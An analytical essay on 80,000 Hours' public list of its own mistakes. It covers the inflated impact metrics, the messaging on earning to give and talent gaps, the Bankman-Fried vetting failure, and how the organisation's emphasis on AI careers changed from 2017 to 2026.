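# 80,000 Hours' "Our mistakes" page and what it admits about AI

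## What the page is, how entries were added and when it stopped

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. It is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded it in July 2011, according to the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA). 80,000 Hours grew out of EA, a movement whose members try to find and act on the most effective ways of doing good. In a 2024 survey that 80,000 Hours cites, 59% of respondents named it as important in getting them involved in EA, a larger share than named anything else. 80,000 Hours runs a website, a podcast, a video programme, one-to-one advising, a headhunting service and a curated public job board. Since early 2025 it has put its active effort into helping people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match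 people across most kinds of mental work.

80,000 Hours uses some specialised terms in its advice. Earning to give means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income, and 80,000 Hours emphasised it heavily in its early years. Career capital is the skills, connections, credentials and savings that help a person have more impact later. Replaceability is the argument that a job has little effect if someone similar would otherwise have done it. For some years the staff said a field or organisation had a "talent gap" when it was short of people rather than money; they later preferred "skill bottleneck", a shortage of people with one specific skill. On AI, it is important to distinguish safety work from capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable models, do both. Older texts call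 these companies AI labs.

*Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours' public list of its own errors, has about fifty entries under ten headings. Each heading is the name of a self-review, the earliest for June to November 2012 and the latest for 2021 and 2022. Roughly two-thirds of the entries concern how the organisation was run, such as office searches that staff abandoned close to signing, accounts that ran months late, web forms that nobody monitored, and a hiring target that several teams missed. The rest concern the advice and its effect on readers. Some of those bear on AI, but none is about taking jobs at AI companies.

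Coverage is uneven. The early headings have one or two entries each, in a plain format of "Mistake" and "What we did". The heading for 2018 has ten, seven of them bullet points under "Smaller mistakes and issues". Those seven include one about the phrase "talent gaps" and one about a data breach at a supplier of web forms. An update for May 2015 to June 2016 has no heading on the page.

### How a mistake reached the page

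80,000 Hours added an entry only after somebody noticed a mistake. In one case, a reader objected to a favourable interview about multi-level marketing, and staff took it down within an hour. In another, 80,000 Hours learned that during a call an adviser had been too relaxed about the risks of some biology research, and that the person being advised had gone on to publish work they later regretted. In other cases, the organisation found the error through its own figures.

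The newsletter mistake shows how long an entry could take to become public. In April 2019 staff removed the sign-up appeal from the home page, assuming that it drew people who were not very engaged. When they checked that assumption about eight months later, in November 2019, they found that those subscribers opened emails at much the same rate as everyone else, and they put the appeal back. Removing it had cut sign-ups by about 40%. The page describes the mistake under the heading for November 2020, but 80,000 Hours did not publish that review until May 2021, a year and a half after the discovery.

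Staff wrote up the mistakes in these periodic reviews. *Summary of our six month evaluation*, from 80,000 Hours' first years, already covers both achievements and mistakes, and links to a commentary by trustees and outside advisers. The text then went onto the mistakes page, often unaltered, so some of its references don't match the page. Under December 2017, staff write "as explained earlier" about a target that isn't explained earlier on the page, and refer to a section on risks "below" that exists only in the review.

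80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) lists ten items under "Mistakes and issues", and the staff copied eight of them to the page. The two they left out both begin with "Maybe". In one, the staff wondered whether they had given too little attention to the very largest career changes. In the other, they reported a complaint that clickbait titles, funny images and start-up styling attracted traffic but hurt credibility, and they resolved to stop using memes.

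80,000 Hours also edited some of the 2018 entries. In the appendix to that year's review, it admitted that it had twice failed to respond to advising applicants when it said it would. On the page, it wrote more gently that staff had twice promised a faster review than they could manage. It also left out an item about a survey on AI policy talent, which staff had found "only moderately useful". But at least one change made the admission stronger. In the appendix, staff were only "unsure" how much computer science ability AI safety research demands, while on the page they write that they should have put more effort into finding out.

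Entries were occasionally updated later. A note from 2020 records the removal of a career quiz that staff had criticised in the 2018 section, and a note from July 2022 appears above the entry on seeming too focused on AI. In December 2017 the staff promised an article for January to clarify their views on career capital. A year later they had drafted two but published neither, and the old article still misrepresented their views. This failure became the leading entry for 2018.

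### The 2019 entry on overstated impact

What 80,000 Hours called the most important mistake it found out about in 2019 concerns how it measured its impact. Its unit was the plan change, meaning that someone changed career plans because of its work. Staff put each plan change into a bucket labelled 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, according to how much more good they expected to result than if 80,000 Hours did not exist. They then added up the labels, so two changes rated 10 and one rated 1 made 21 points. If someone became an AI strategy researcher at OpenAI, or a manager at an EA nonprofit, in significant part because of 80,000 Hours, the change would typically be rated 100.

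In its review for December 2018, 80,000 Hours counted 20 changes rated 100 and one rated 1,000 over its whole history. Staff reduced each rating, sometimes by 80% or more, to account for the chance that the change would have happened anyway. For the most valuable changes, they also spoke to the person involved and wrote a case study.

Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at 80,000 Hours' main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), then went back to some of the same people and asked in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some described a significantly smaller role for it than the 2018 review had. Cotra estimated that the review had overstated the impact of the tracked changes by a factor of two. 80,000 Hours rechecked its earlier claims against a stricter standard, and five changes that it had rated 100 or more failed. If all five were among the 21 in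 the 2018 review, they made up about a quarter of that list.

The 2018 review calculated that 27 years of staff labour had produced about 6,000 points, or 100 points for every 0.45 staff-years. The staff judged a typical change rated 100 to be worth a year or more of labour about as effective as their own, which is more than double the labour it took. If the impact was half as large, 100 points took 0.9 staff-years, which removes most of the margin at the low end of that judgement. Halving the impact matters far less to their other comparison, in which donors and researchers typically valued a change of this size at $1 million to $3 million in donations, against $45,000 of spending. The staff warned, though, that this method could overstate their impact.

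The staff concluded that the cause was their excessive optimism about how easy it is to redirect a career, especially for people with existing ties to EA, whom others in the movement were often helping in the same direction. They also found that, when 80,000 Hours had only sped up a change, they had not properly allowed for the career capital the person would have built in the meantime. Their estimates of opportunity cost were confused in a way that probably made the results look better. Many donors had not found the points system useful.

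The repair took roughly one full-time post over 2019 and produced two new systems. One quickly rates a wide range of plan changes against set criteria. The other examines in depth the few changes that account for most of the expected value, and for these a person's own word that 80,000 Hours changed their course is no longer enough. Under this stricter standard, 80,000 Hours (2021) added 12 top plan changes in its review for November 2020 and removed one after re-evaluating it. But the staff conceded that the ratings rested on many judgement calls and that the new system seemed to miss a substantial part of their impact.

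The staff had already interviewed people behind their top plan changes but had not seen how large the problem was. Only an outsider with a funder's reasons for asking asked the more detailed questions.

### Reading the dates

"Annual review Nov 2020" refers to the date of a review, which a reader could easily confuse with the date when 80,000 Hours admitted its mistake. The organisation sent a private version of that review to a couple of its biggest donors in November 2020 and released an edited version in May 2021. It had also delayed publishing the previous two reviews until it heard from some of its largest donors, so that others would know its funding position before it asked for their support. The review for December 2018 came out in May 2019, and the one for December 2019 came out in April 2020.

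GiveWell, which evaluates charities, keeps a better record of when it added entries to its own mistakes page. It notes beside an item the year it was first posted, and lists earlier versions of the page going back to 2015. 80,000 Hours gives no posting dates for individual entries, so the closest substitute is the publication date of the matching review. Even that date is slightly uncertain for 2015, because 80,000 Hours' *Review of program performance May 2015* (2015), a companion to that year's main review, exists under web addresses from both July and August.

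The table applies these dates to the entries on earning to give, talent gaps and AI.

| Entry | Review | Review published | Stated trigger | Stated fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too close an association with earning to give | June 2014 – April 2015 | July or August 2015 | Many people at an EA conference in August 2014 saw 80,000 Hours mainly as an advocate of earning to give | None in the entry |
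| The phrase "talent gaps" | 2018 | May 2019 | Confusion in the EA community; no particular event | An article explaining the misunderstanding; "skill bottlenecks" as the new phrase |
| Too much trust in its talent survey | 2018 | May 2019 | None in the entry | A clearer account of the survey's weaknesses |
| Ability needed for AI safety research | 2018 | May 2019 | Conversations with people in the field in early 2018 | A revised career review; more research on who suits the work |
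| Heavy early investment in AI policy articles | 2018 | May 2019 | Repeated difficulty over how to frame the career path | None in the entry |
| Seeming too focused on AI | November 2020 | May 2021 | Readers' remarks and an informal poll in early 2020 | Broader lists of careers and problems; a podcast episode airing doubts |
| Sam Bankman-Fried as a model of earning to give | 2021–2022 | March 2023 | The collapse of the crypto exchange FTX in November 2022 | Removal of most references; new vetting procedures |

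Four of the seven came out with a single review, in May 2019, and all four were among the bullet points for smaller matters.

### How the list stopped

80,000 Hours last added entries to the page as part of its review of 2021 and 2022. When 80,000 Hours (2023) published that review in March 2023, it mentioned that it had also updated the mistakes page.

80,000 Hours did not announce that the list was closed when it stopped adding entries. An older copy of *Our mistakes* already contains the entries for 2021 and 2022, and in its introduction the staff call the page a selection of lessons and say they may update it further. By 22 August 2026, a notice had replaced that introduction. In it, 80,000 Hours says that it last updated the page in early 2023 and no longer actively maintains it, that it continues to learn from its mistakes internally, and that its organisational reviews are now the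 best source of its public thinking about its activities. The notice is undated and may have been posted long after the last entry.

The "Last updated" date is not quite exact, either. In the older copy, Cotra works at Open Philanthropy. In the August 2026 copy, she works at Coefficient Giving, a name the foundation adopted only in late 2025. So someone has edited the text since early 2023, if only to change the name.

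The Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours' former parent organisation, has also stopped updating its list of mistakes, and has put a similar notice on the page, *Mistakes we've made*.

### What the reviews offer instead

The next review after March 2023 appeared in September 2025 and covers 2023 to mid-2025. In it, 80,000 Hours explained that it had first considered publishing no review, since it was not raising money. It settled on what it called a "minimal version", with updates on past events but no "opinionated reflections" or future plans. It also warned that the brevity made the review more positive than it would otherwise have been, partly because challenges are harder to write about clearly. This is candid, but it undercuts the notice on the mistakes page, which sends readers to the reviews for the organisation's thinking, because the organisation deliberately left most of that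 thinking out of this one.

It does report setbacks. Over two and a half years 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on paid marketing, mostly social media advertisements and YouTube channel sponsorships. An internal analysis in the second quarter of 2025 suggested that the advertisements were not attracting especially promising users as cheaply as staff wanted, and they cut yearly marketing spending from about $3 million to about $1 million. Under the old practice this might well have become an entry with some account of what staff could have checked sooner, as the newsletter appeal did. Here it appears under a heading about a team that "pivoted away" from advertising, next to the remark that results had generally been strong. The long run of interim chief executives after the FTX collapse is described similarly. Staff call it challenging because it made ambitious long-term plans harder, but they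 do not ask whether anyone should have ended it earlier.

The remark about not raising money also helps explain why the earlier reviews were candid. The reviews from December 2017 onwards dealt with fundraising, and the largest donors gave input on or saw several of them before the public did. A section on mistakes was useful to people deciding whether to give. Once 80,000 Hours stopped asking for money, it seems to have seen less reason to write one.

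80,000 Hours has since changed the format again, replacing its in-depth reviews with shorter updates every six months, according to its *Organisational reviews* page. The *Half-year update* for the second half of 2025 has no section on mistakes. Staff do report that the job board missed its fourth-quarter target for clicks because they had prioritised a new user portal. They also report, from a survey of 91 organisations, that the board was sending employers more weak candidates than in 2024. Neither result concerns whether any of the advice was wrong. On 5 September 2026, the 2025 update was still the only half-year update listed, with none yet for the first half of 2026.

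## Earning to give and talent gaps

In August 2014, 80,000 Hours staff attended an EA conference in San Francisco and found that many people there saw them mainly as advocates of earning to give. In the resulting entry on the mistakes page, 80,000 Hours called these attendees "supposedly the people who know us best". Staff blamed the misperception on the idea being memorable and popular with the press, but they also thought they could have done a lot more to show that they cared about other things. They said they had put off people who would otherwise have taken an interest.

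On this account, 80,000 Hours held a sound view but communicated it badly, so readers came away with a different one. An error of judgement would mean the view itself was wrong. The difference matters because clearer writing can't fix bad advice, and because any organisation would rather say it was misunderstood than admit it was wrong.

In the entry, staff write that they have "always believed" earning to give to be one strategy among many, and that they think a minority should pursue it. Strictly, the "always" applies only to the first claim. MacAskill (2015) was franker in *80,000 Hours thinks that only a small proportion of people should earn...*, posted in the summer of the year after the conference. He wrote that staff used to believe "at least a large proportion of people" should earn to give long term, and that at the launch they had led with the idea "very heavily as a marketing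 strategy". After a discussion on Facebook, he explained that the marketing remark meant staff had often used earning to give to illustrate their advice and had not pushed back when journalists wanted to focus on it. The people at the conference were therefore partly out of date rather than simply mistaken, because they remembered a view that 80,000 Hours had once held and promoted. The entry doesn't mention that staff changed their minds.

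### The post that overshot

MacAskill wrote the post to correct the misconception. He asked the team at 80,000 Hours what portion of altruistic graduates from a good university, open to any career, should aim to earn to give in the long term. The four answers were 10%, 15%, 15% and 20%. He explained the low figures mostly by pointing to money that was already on its way. Good Ventures, a foundation with several billion dollars, planned to spend most of it over the next 30 to 40 years, and research on the responsible development of AI had gone in a couple of years from an extreme niche to a field with major donors.

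He also added caveats that the title leaves out. He noted that the poll was only a straw poll, and that anyone who thought cash transfers to the very poor were among the best uses of money should probably put the figure above 10%. He also thought that far too few altruistic people outside EA considered earning to give at all.

Years later, in the entry about seeming too focused on AI, staff recalled that a post about earning to give had "created a much stronger meme than we intended", and gave this as a reason for choosing milder fixes. They don't name the post, but they compare it to a hypothetical one announcing that most people in EA should not work on AI, so MacAskill's is the obvious match.

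The first pushback came within weeks. Wildeford (2015), in *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people should earn...*, suggested a share closer to 50%, if not as high as 80%. By 2019 some people on the EA Forum were complaining that the community had made earning to give "so uncool", and that it had almost vanished from forum posts over the previous three years. Others disagreed, and one commenter could hardly think of anyone in EA who looked down on donors. It is hard to tell how much MacAskill's post contributed to the change in mood, because 80,000 Hours soon published a second message that also pointed people away from earning to give.

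### What "talent gap" meant

The first reason on MacAskill's list was that EA organisations reported being shorter of talent than of money. In November 2015 Todd devoted an 80,000 Hours article to this point, *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*. It partly answers a recent forum post that, like Wildeford's, put the right share of people earning to give at 50–80%. The post used the example of the Against Malaria Foundation, which needs only a couple of staff but can absorb millions of dollars, so one person doing the work might need as many as four earning to pay for it. Todd replied that GiveWell had picked the foundation because it lacked money. Using GiveWell itself as the example leads to the opposite conclusion, because it needed people more than money.

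Todd defined a cause as constrained by a particular type of talent when one more paid worker with that talent would bring far more progress than a donation the size of the worker's salary. For example, a field has a gap for biosecurity experts if it would gain far more from one more expert on $80,000 a year than from an $80,000 donation. The same field may have no gap for other kinds of workers.

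By 2018, 80,000 Hours and other organisations sometimes used a different definition: an organisation was "talent constrained" when someone who could take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more by taking it than by earning to give. This definition applies only to people who would get an offer, however few they are. An institute might turn down a million dollars to keep one unusual researcher, reject 199 of 200 applicants for its next post, and still be talent constrained in this sense.

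Many readers heard something simpler, that EA needed talented people and therefore needed them. Todd's wording contributed to that reading, although his definition included the X, he listed the kinds of people he had in mind, and he conceded that only a fraction of people could fill any given gap. His title and most of his headings contrasted "talent" with "funding" as if each were a single thing. In a footnote, he also speculated that a shortage of trustworthy people with the right values could make the world "in a sense, generally talent constrained". He called that argument especially uncertain, so it would be unfair to give it much weight. Three years later, staff wrote that problem areas are "rarely generically 'talent constrained'".

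### The talent survey

80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) surveyed 37 people, mostly leaders at EA organisations and including three from 80,000 Hours. The organisations rated themselves more constrained by talent (2.8 on a scale up to 4) than by funding (1.5). They were usually willing to give up several hundred thousand dollars in donations to have the right junior person three years sooner, and over a million for the right senior person. The survey page also invited readers who wanted to work at these organisations to book a one-to-one conversation.

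Forum readers asked why, if a junior hire was worth that much, these organisations were hiring so slowly and turning away people who looked qualified. Staff answered in 80,000 Hours' *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value...* (2018) that the organisations had hired something like 30 to 50 people over the past year, which was more than it might seem. They also allowed that the survey answers could be wrong, and called the figures "far from a decisive consideration" for working at those organisations. The survey question was about the value of typical recent hires, whom the employer had already found. Looking for another takes money and senior staff time and causes delay, so it can make sense to pay a great deal to keep someone without opening a new post.

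In the 2018 entry on the survey, staff say they should have been more sceptical of these values and of the discount rates, meaning how much more leaders would give for a hire now than for one later. About half the leaders said they would give up two suitable hires in two years' time for their latest one. Staff had thought too little about how much senior time a recruit can take up, and they rightly call this an error of judgement. They add that it doesn't change their core advice. That may be right, but if so, the figures had made the advice seem more authoritative without actually supporting it.

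### "Skill bottlenecks"

People were criticising the phrase "talent gap" months before 80,000 Hours corrected its use. In May 2018, the forum post *EA doesn't have a talent gap* argued for breaking gaps down by cause, and a commenter objected that the whole debate focused on organisations with an EA label. 80,000 Hours published its correction, *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*, on 12 November 2018. Staff called the confusion "partly our fault", discussed nine misconceptions and proposed naming the specific skill a field lacks. For AI, their examples included machine learning researchers who understand safety, and people able to run a nonprofit with fewer than 50 staff.

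The article's most useful point is that a talent gap may be evidence that most people can't easily help, which is the opposite of the popular reading. Employers struggle to fill a post because they want a rare combination of skills. A typical hiring process accepts 1–10% of applicants, so staff calculated that an organisation three times as keen to hire as the average would still accept only 3–30%.

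The entry on the mistakes page is two sentences long and mostly points readers to the article. People were still finding the old phrase in the 2015 post and the survey, but staff did not add warnings to them until April 2019, five months after the article came out. The surveys also kept using the old vocabulary. According to the blog post *Is EA bottlenecked*, organisations in the 2019 survey rated themselves 3 out of 5 for talent constraint and 1 out of 5 for funding constraint.

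### What applicants heard

In February 2019 a job-seeker posted *After one year of applying for EA jobs* on the EA Forum under a pseudonym. The author had ranked 16th of around 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying. In twelve months they applied for 20 positions, abandoned three applications partway and received no offer from the rest. The applications took seven to eight weeks of full-time work, and perhaps twice that including searching and planning. One research programme rejected them after 50 hours of work. Only four of the 20 application processes paid for any of their time.

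Asked in the comments why they had kept going, the author first cited their belief that EA organisations "were really talent-starved and needed me" and that a job would be easy to get. They called this "clearly my fault", but added that they had read most of 80,000 Hours' advice, gone to several conferences and talked to dozens of people, and that it was quite easy to get that impression. Another commenter reported more than 20 failed applications in seven months, with worsening depression and anxiety, and had begun to stop thinking of themselves as part of EA.

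These people chose to write because things had gone badly, and the first author knew nobody else who had applied for as many jobs. A third person in the thread spent about 70 hours on interviews and tests, found the process fair and got a job. So we can't tell from these accounts how common the harm was, but they show how it happened and that the November article had not reached everyone. When a reader complained that smart, motivated people were going to waste despite all the talk of talent constraints, an 80,000 Hours staff member replied by pointing to the article.

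Evidence from employers makes it harder for 80,000 Hours to maintain that it was misunderstood. Open Philanthropy hired five generalist research analysts from its 2018 recruitment round. In *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*, Muehlhauser reported that more than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés and seemed well aligned with the foundation's mission. The foundation lacked the capacity to work out who would be good and to train them. Even with most late-stage candidates, staff couldn't judge how good they were until about two months into a three-month trial.

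Yet "generalist researchers" came third among the skills that leaders in the 2018 survey expected to need, and four of the 37 respondents worked at Open Philanthropy. That category names a specific kind of person, as the November article recommends, but Open Philanthropy still had far more promising applicants than it could use. Strong résumés don't prove that the applicants would have done the job well, and 80,000 Hours had said in the article that management capacity can be the real limit. But for this kind of role at least, the diagnosis was incomplete, and changing "talent" to "skill" would not have fixed it.

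The entry on outside jobs, from the December 2019 review, covers the other half of the problem. Staff had noticed the year before that people in EA were too focused on jobs at EA organisations, given how few there were, and suspected that their own "miscommunications" had contributed. They published a post saying so, but it did not prevent the frustrated forum threads of 2019. In hindsight, they would have written more short posts and raised the subject on the podcast.

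This diagnosis seems too kind to 80,000 Hours. The German applicant had also considered biosecurity work anywhere, but EA positions "were the positions I heard about", partly because 80,000 Hours sent emails about them and never about a job in biosecurity. Staff surveyed EA organisations, knew their leaders and passed on their vacancies, so a reader could reasonably infer that the important jobs were there. More podcast episodes would not have changed that pattern. Expanding the job board did address it, because nearly all the added vacancies were outside EA organisations.

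### Career capital

The same defence appears in the heading of a 2017 entry, "People misunderstand our views on career capital". Engaged readers were going into consulting, software engineering and tech entrepreneurship to build general skills, although staff thought these were rarely the best early options for someone focused on the top problems. Staff now believed that most people should enter a priority path directly or perhaps go to graduate school. They compared this to earlier misunderstandings of earning to give and replaceability.

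But readers had understood the advice correctly. In his 2015 post MacAskill wrote that "we often recommend trying consulting after graduation", and until 2017 consulting and tech entrepreneurship topped a career ranking on the website. Below the heading, staff concede that they had put too much emphasis on flexibility, and the 2018 follow-up refers to how their views "have changed". 80,000 Hours had changed its advice but described the problem as a misunderstanding. Staff did not add a warning to the old article until about a year after the first entry, and they agreed that a critic on the EA Forum had been right to object.

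### Sam Bankman-Fried

Before the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, 80,000 Hours had presented FTX's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, as a positive example of earning to give and had interviewed him on its podcast. US prosecutors indicted him after the collapse. Staff describe featuring him so prominently as "a mistake we deeply regret and feel humbled by". They removed most references to him but kept his "reader story" and the podcast page, with notes about the collapse, for the public record. In February 2023, Brenton Mayer, then interim chief executive of 80,000 Hours, wrote that they regretted "putting our trust in him".

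The choice of Bankman-Fried as an example follows naturally from the earlier corrections. Once staff thought that only a minority should earn to give, the strongest remaining cases were people who could earn enormous sums. Todd's 2015 list of people who should still consider it includes those with an excellent fit for "tech entrepreneurship or quant trading" and those the press had already covered for earning to give. Bankman-Fried met both descriptions. Advice that relies on a few exceptional earners also depends more on how each one behaves and makes their money.

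Staff treat the error mainly as a vetting failure and say they have updated their procedures for such stories. They don't say what checks they had made on Bankman-Fried, or whether better ones could have caught anything before November 2022. They wrote that they were still working through the wider questions, including the potential for harm in careers, and had begun to update some of their articles.

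## What the page admits about its advice on AI

80,000 Hours says it has ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016, so readers were right to think it cared a great deal about AI. The mistake it admitted in its review for November 2020 was leading its most engaged readers to think, from about 2017 to 2019, that it cared about AI to the exclusion of other longtermist priorities (problems chosen for their effect on the long-run future, such as engineered pandemics). Unlike in the entry on career capital, staff took the blame in the heading and wrote that they had "caused" readers to believe this.

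One of their examples was a forum post from November 2019, *Does 80,000 Hours focus too much on AI risk?*, by a pseudonymous user called EarlyVelcro. EarlyVelcro saw "a single, narrow focus on recruiting people to AI safety" in the home page article that set out 80,000 Hours' main advice. EarlyVelcro thought staff mentioned climate change and nuclear war only to dismiss them as not neglected, and offered global health and factory farming mainly to people who don't focus on the long term. That left AI and pandemics, and staff rated pandemics as less pressing. EarlyVelcro also doubted the priority itself, because AGI might be decades away, some safety researchers expected AI to be safe by default, and hardly anyone could do productive safety research.

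Todd replied that EarlyVelcro was misrepresenting the advice. He said that only two of the nine priority career paths were directly about AI safety, and he doubted that many readers would conclude that EA should focus on AI alone. Another commenter found this count "slightly disingenuous", since many of the other paths could help AI safety indirectly. Howie Lempel, also on the staff, conceded that the article might give the impression that AI dominated, and he thought 80,000 Hours' content had been "particularly heavy on AI over the last year". He expected AI to make up a smaller share over the next few years.

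### The poll

In early 2020 Mayer asked several highly engaged members of the EA community to estimate how important 80,000 Hours considered AI relative to other longtermist priorities. He then asked staff for their actual views. The community members overestimated how highly staff valued AI careers, relative to those other priorities, by a factor of 2–5. They also thought staff wanted about twice as large a share of the community's labour to go to AI as staff actually did.

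Staff gave no percentages in the entry, but wrote that their views roughly matched the average answer at the 2019 EA Leaders Forum, a meeting for people from EA organisations. In 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), Todd wrote that attendees at a similar meeting in 2020 wanted 28% of the community's resources to go to AI, and that his own ideal was "roughly similar". If staff wanted about 28%, engaged readers believed they wanted double that, or 56% of the community working on AI. This is only a rough guide, because Todd's figures combine money and labour and the poll was about labour.

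Todd also estimated that AI got only about 13% of resources in 2019. So readers were right that 80,000 Hours wanted many more people to move into AI, but they misjudged how many.

The poll is weak evidence. It was informal, and staff didn't publish the number of people, the wording of the questions or how Mayer chose whom to ask. The range of 2–5 could come from a handful of answers. Mayer also asked only about highly engaged people, so we can't tell what ordinary visitors to the website believed. Still, the result fits what EarlyVelcro wrote, and staff said many other readers had described them in similar terms.

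The comparison was with other longtermist priorities, so the entry also doesn't cover EarlyVelcro's complaint about poverty and animal welfare. EarlyVelcro had understood 80,000 Hours fairly well on that point but disagreed.

### A mild correction, then a note

Staff described two main fixes. They aired doubts about EA's focus on AI, especially in a podcast interview with the researcher Ben Garfinkel, and published broader lists of problems and careers they would be glad to see readers explore. Both fixes were under way before the poll. In the November 2019 thread, Todd said that recording with Garfinkel had begun, and Lempel said that staff were compiling a longer list of promising areas. Staff acknowledge in the entry that they were already considering several of the fixes.

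With the post on earning to give in mind, the staff decided not to say bluntly that most people in EA should not work on AI, although this would have been true if they wanted about 28% of the community working on it. Their worry about an overreaction was reasonable, since it would have harmed work on what was still their top problem. But their milder approach left readers to work out the staff's real view from a podcast episode and some longer lists. Todd's figures came out in August 2021, three months after the entry, in an article about EA as a whole. Staff don't report repeating the poll, so nobody outside can check whether the fixes worked.

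In July 2022, 80,000 Hours added a note above the entry saying that their content no longer made them seem more focused on AI than they were, and that recent content had more likely underemphasised how high a priority they considered it. They called AI safety "probably the most pressing problem of our time", but still wanted people to work on other issues.

The note doesn't withdraw the original admission, since 80,000 Hours could have given too strong an impression in 2019 and too weak a one in 2022. Staff had chosen mild fixes so that readers wouldn't overcorrect, but the note suggests that 80,000 Hours' own output may have overcorrected instead. Staff may also have come to care more about AI while the content stayed the same. They give no figures in the note and don't say whether their views had changed, so we can't tell which happened.

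### Two smaller entries from 2018

The 2018 entry on AI safety research concerns a change in the standard of ability needed for the work. Early that year, leading people in the field told staff that someone choosing this path should be able to get into one of the world's top three or so machine learning PhD programmes. 80,000 Hours then published a looser standard, the ability to get into a top-ten programme, and said it was still unsure what to recommend.

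Meanwhile, some people whom staff had advised in 2017 were following older guidance, and staff weren't confident enough in the new standard to tell them to switch. Staff were reassured that most of these people were doing graduate study in machine learning, which is also good preparation for AI policy, engineering or earning to give. That limits the harm, but a PhD takes years, and staff could have asked the same experts before giving the advice. The strict standard also made the impression of a single-minded focus on AI more harmful. A reader who thought 80,000 Hours really valued only AI safety, and who couldn't get into a top programme, might well have concluded that it had little to offer them.

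The other entry concerns AI policy. Staff thought it "may have been inefficient" to put so much work into articles on this career path before the people pioneering it had settled how to describe it. Each time they wanted to publish something, the framing caused controversy within the community. The discussions helped settle some of those questions, but 80,000 Hours published less than it had expected. The mistake mostly used up staff time, and nothing in the entry suggests that the advice misled anyone.

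### The shift to AGI in 2025

80,000 Hours had once regretted seeming to focus on AI, but in March 2025 it adopted much of that focus. Its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, announced the change on the EA Forum in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). Staff thought it plausible that frontier AI companies would develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. There was still time to influence the laws and norms for AI, because governments had not yet settled them. 80,000 Hours also had too few writers and researchers to cover AI safety well alongside everything else.

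The podcast changed the most. Luisa Rodriguez, one of its hosts, wrote that only about 12 of the 38 main episodes in 2024 had been about AI, which she felt didn't match the urgency of the issue. Staff aimed to raise the share to about 80%. They planned to stop writing new articles on topics unrelated to AI but keep the old ones online. Headhunting would keep its existing focus on AI, and advisers expected to speak to much the same people as before.

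Several objections came from people who largely agreed about AI. One commenter, zdgroff, worked on AI full time but thought it was too uncertain which cause was most important for a central EA organisation to commit to one. They cited survey results in which about 30% of people in EA said they would not have got involved if EA hadn't focused on their top cause. Another, Rockwell, wanted a separate organisation for AGI, because a broad careers service with thirteen years of work and trust behind it would be hard to replace. Arden Koehler, who led the website, answered that a new organisation would take a lot of time and that 80,000 Hours existed to promote whatever its staff thought most pressing. She accepted that the audience might shrink.

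Romain Barbe, who had managed the French translation of 80,000 Hours' guide, gave an example of the kind of reader this could lose. Barbe found EA while looking for ways to do good through work, and would have skipped a website about AI careers. After reading more widely, Barbe came to see existential risk as a top priority and gave the largest part of the previous year's donations to AI. This is only one person's story, but it suggests that a broad website may recruit people to AI who would ignore a narrow one. That is a better argument against the shift than an appeal to fairness between causes. Staff hoped to make up for lost readers by reaching new audiences, such as older people who respond to urgency.

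One clear advantage of the new focus was openness. Noah Birnbaum, who helped run the EA group at the University of Chicago, said that organisers had already felt uncomfortable sending newcomers to 80,000 Hours for general advice because they knew how much it leaned towards AI, and that they would now probably stop. Neel Nanda thought it far better for 80,000 Hours to be open about its strong views than to give "the mere appearance of openness". On this view, the announcement solved the problem of 2020 by bringing the organisation's public image into line with what staff believed.

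Commenters also questioned the evidence. Staff had cited a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus, and David Mathers pointed out that an AI could meet its definition of AGI by passing a few tests, without being able to do most office jobs. Bowerman agreed that the forecast was a mediocre proxy and said he had included it mainly to show how far forecasts had moved. Staff later softened the date as well. The version on 80,000 Hours' own site, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, referred to "AGI by 2030" until January 2026 and now refers to the next decade. In a footnote, staff say they think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but they give neither period more than a 50% chance.

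### Narrowing further in 2026

This later date did not lead 80,000 Hours to broaden its work again. In its May 2026 strategy statement, it calls existential-scale problems caused by advanced AI the most pressing in the world "by a considerable margin". It counts AI-enabled biological risks and extreme concentrations of power among them, so its focus on AI now includes some work that Mayer's poll might have treated as a competing priority. Staff still call the organisation cause-neutral, because they would change the strategy if they stopped believing AI was the most pressing problem. In 2025 they said they planned to identify signs that the new approach was going wrong, but they list none in the 2026 statement.

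In July 2026 the 80,000 Hours job board stopped listing mid-career and senior posts in global health, animal welfare and climate change. Its manager explained why in *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board*. That year's models, including Claude Mythos and GPT-5.3-Codex, had improved faster than the manager expected, and a plateau in AI progress now seemed very unlikely. The manager therefore thought experienced people would do more good in jobs related to transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world dramatically. The board kept junior posts in the three fields, partly in the hope that people would build skills there and later use them on AI. It also kept its listings in biosecurity, nuclear security and EA community building, and made its links to other job boards more prominent.

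The manager conceded that work outside AI remains much more tractable and that "we could be wrong", but thought the urgency of AI outweighed this. One supporting argument was that about 88% of the board's users since the 2025 shift had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to AI. But by then 80,000 Hours had publicly narrowed its focus and raised the bar for other jobs, so the figure partly reflects its own choices. The manager also argued that a person's fit for a type of job usually doesn't depend on the cause, since every field needs operations and communications staff. This is least true of the people the change affects most, such as a mid-career malaria specialist, who can't take fifteen years of expertise into AI policy as easily as an accountant can.

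The decision had some precedent. In 2021 Todd had already estimated that global health received 30% of EA's resources and should ideally receive 9%, and 80,000 Hours advised people who were unsure whether to choose it or a neglected area to "default away from global health".

### Was the 2020 entry right?

The entry still looks right as an account of what staff believed at the time. Someone choosing between AI and biosecurity in 2018 might have relied on a badly inflated idea of how much more 80,000 Hours valued AI, and that idea was wrong then, whatever staff came to think seven years later. The poll is the entry's weak point, but staff knew their own views and had seen readers misstate them.

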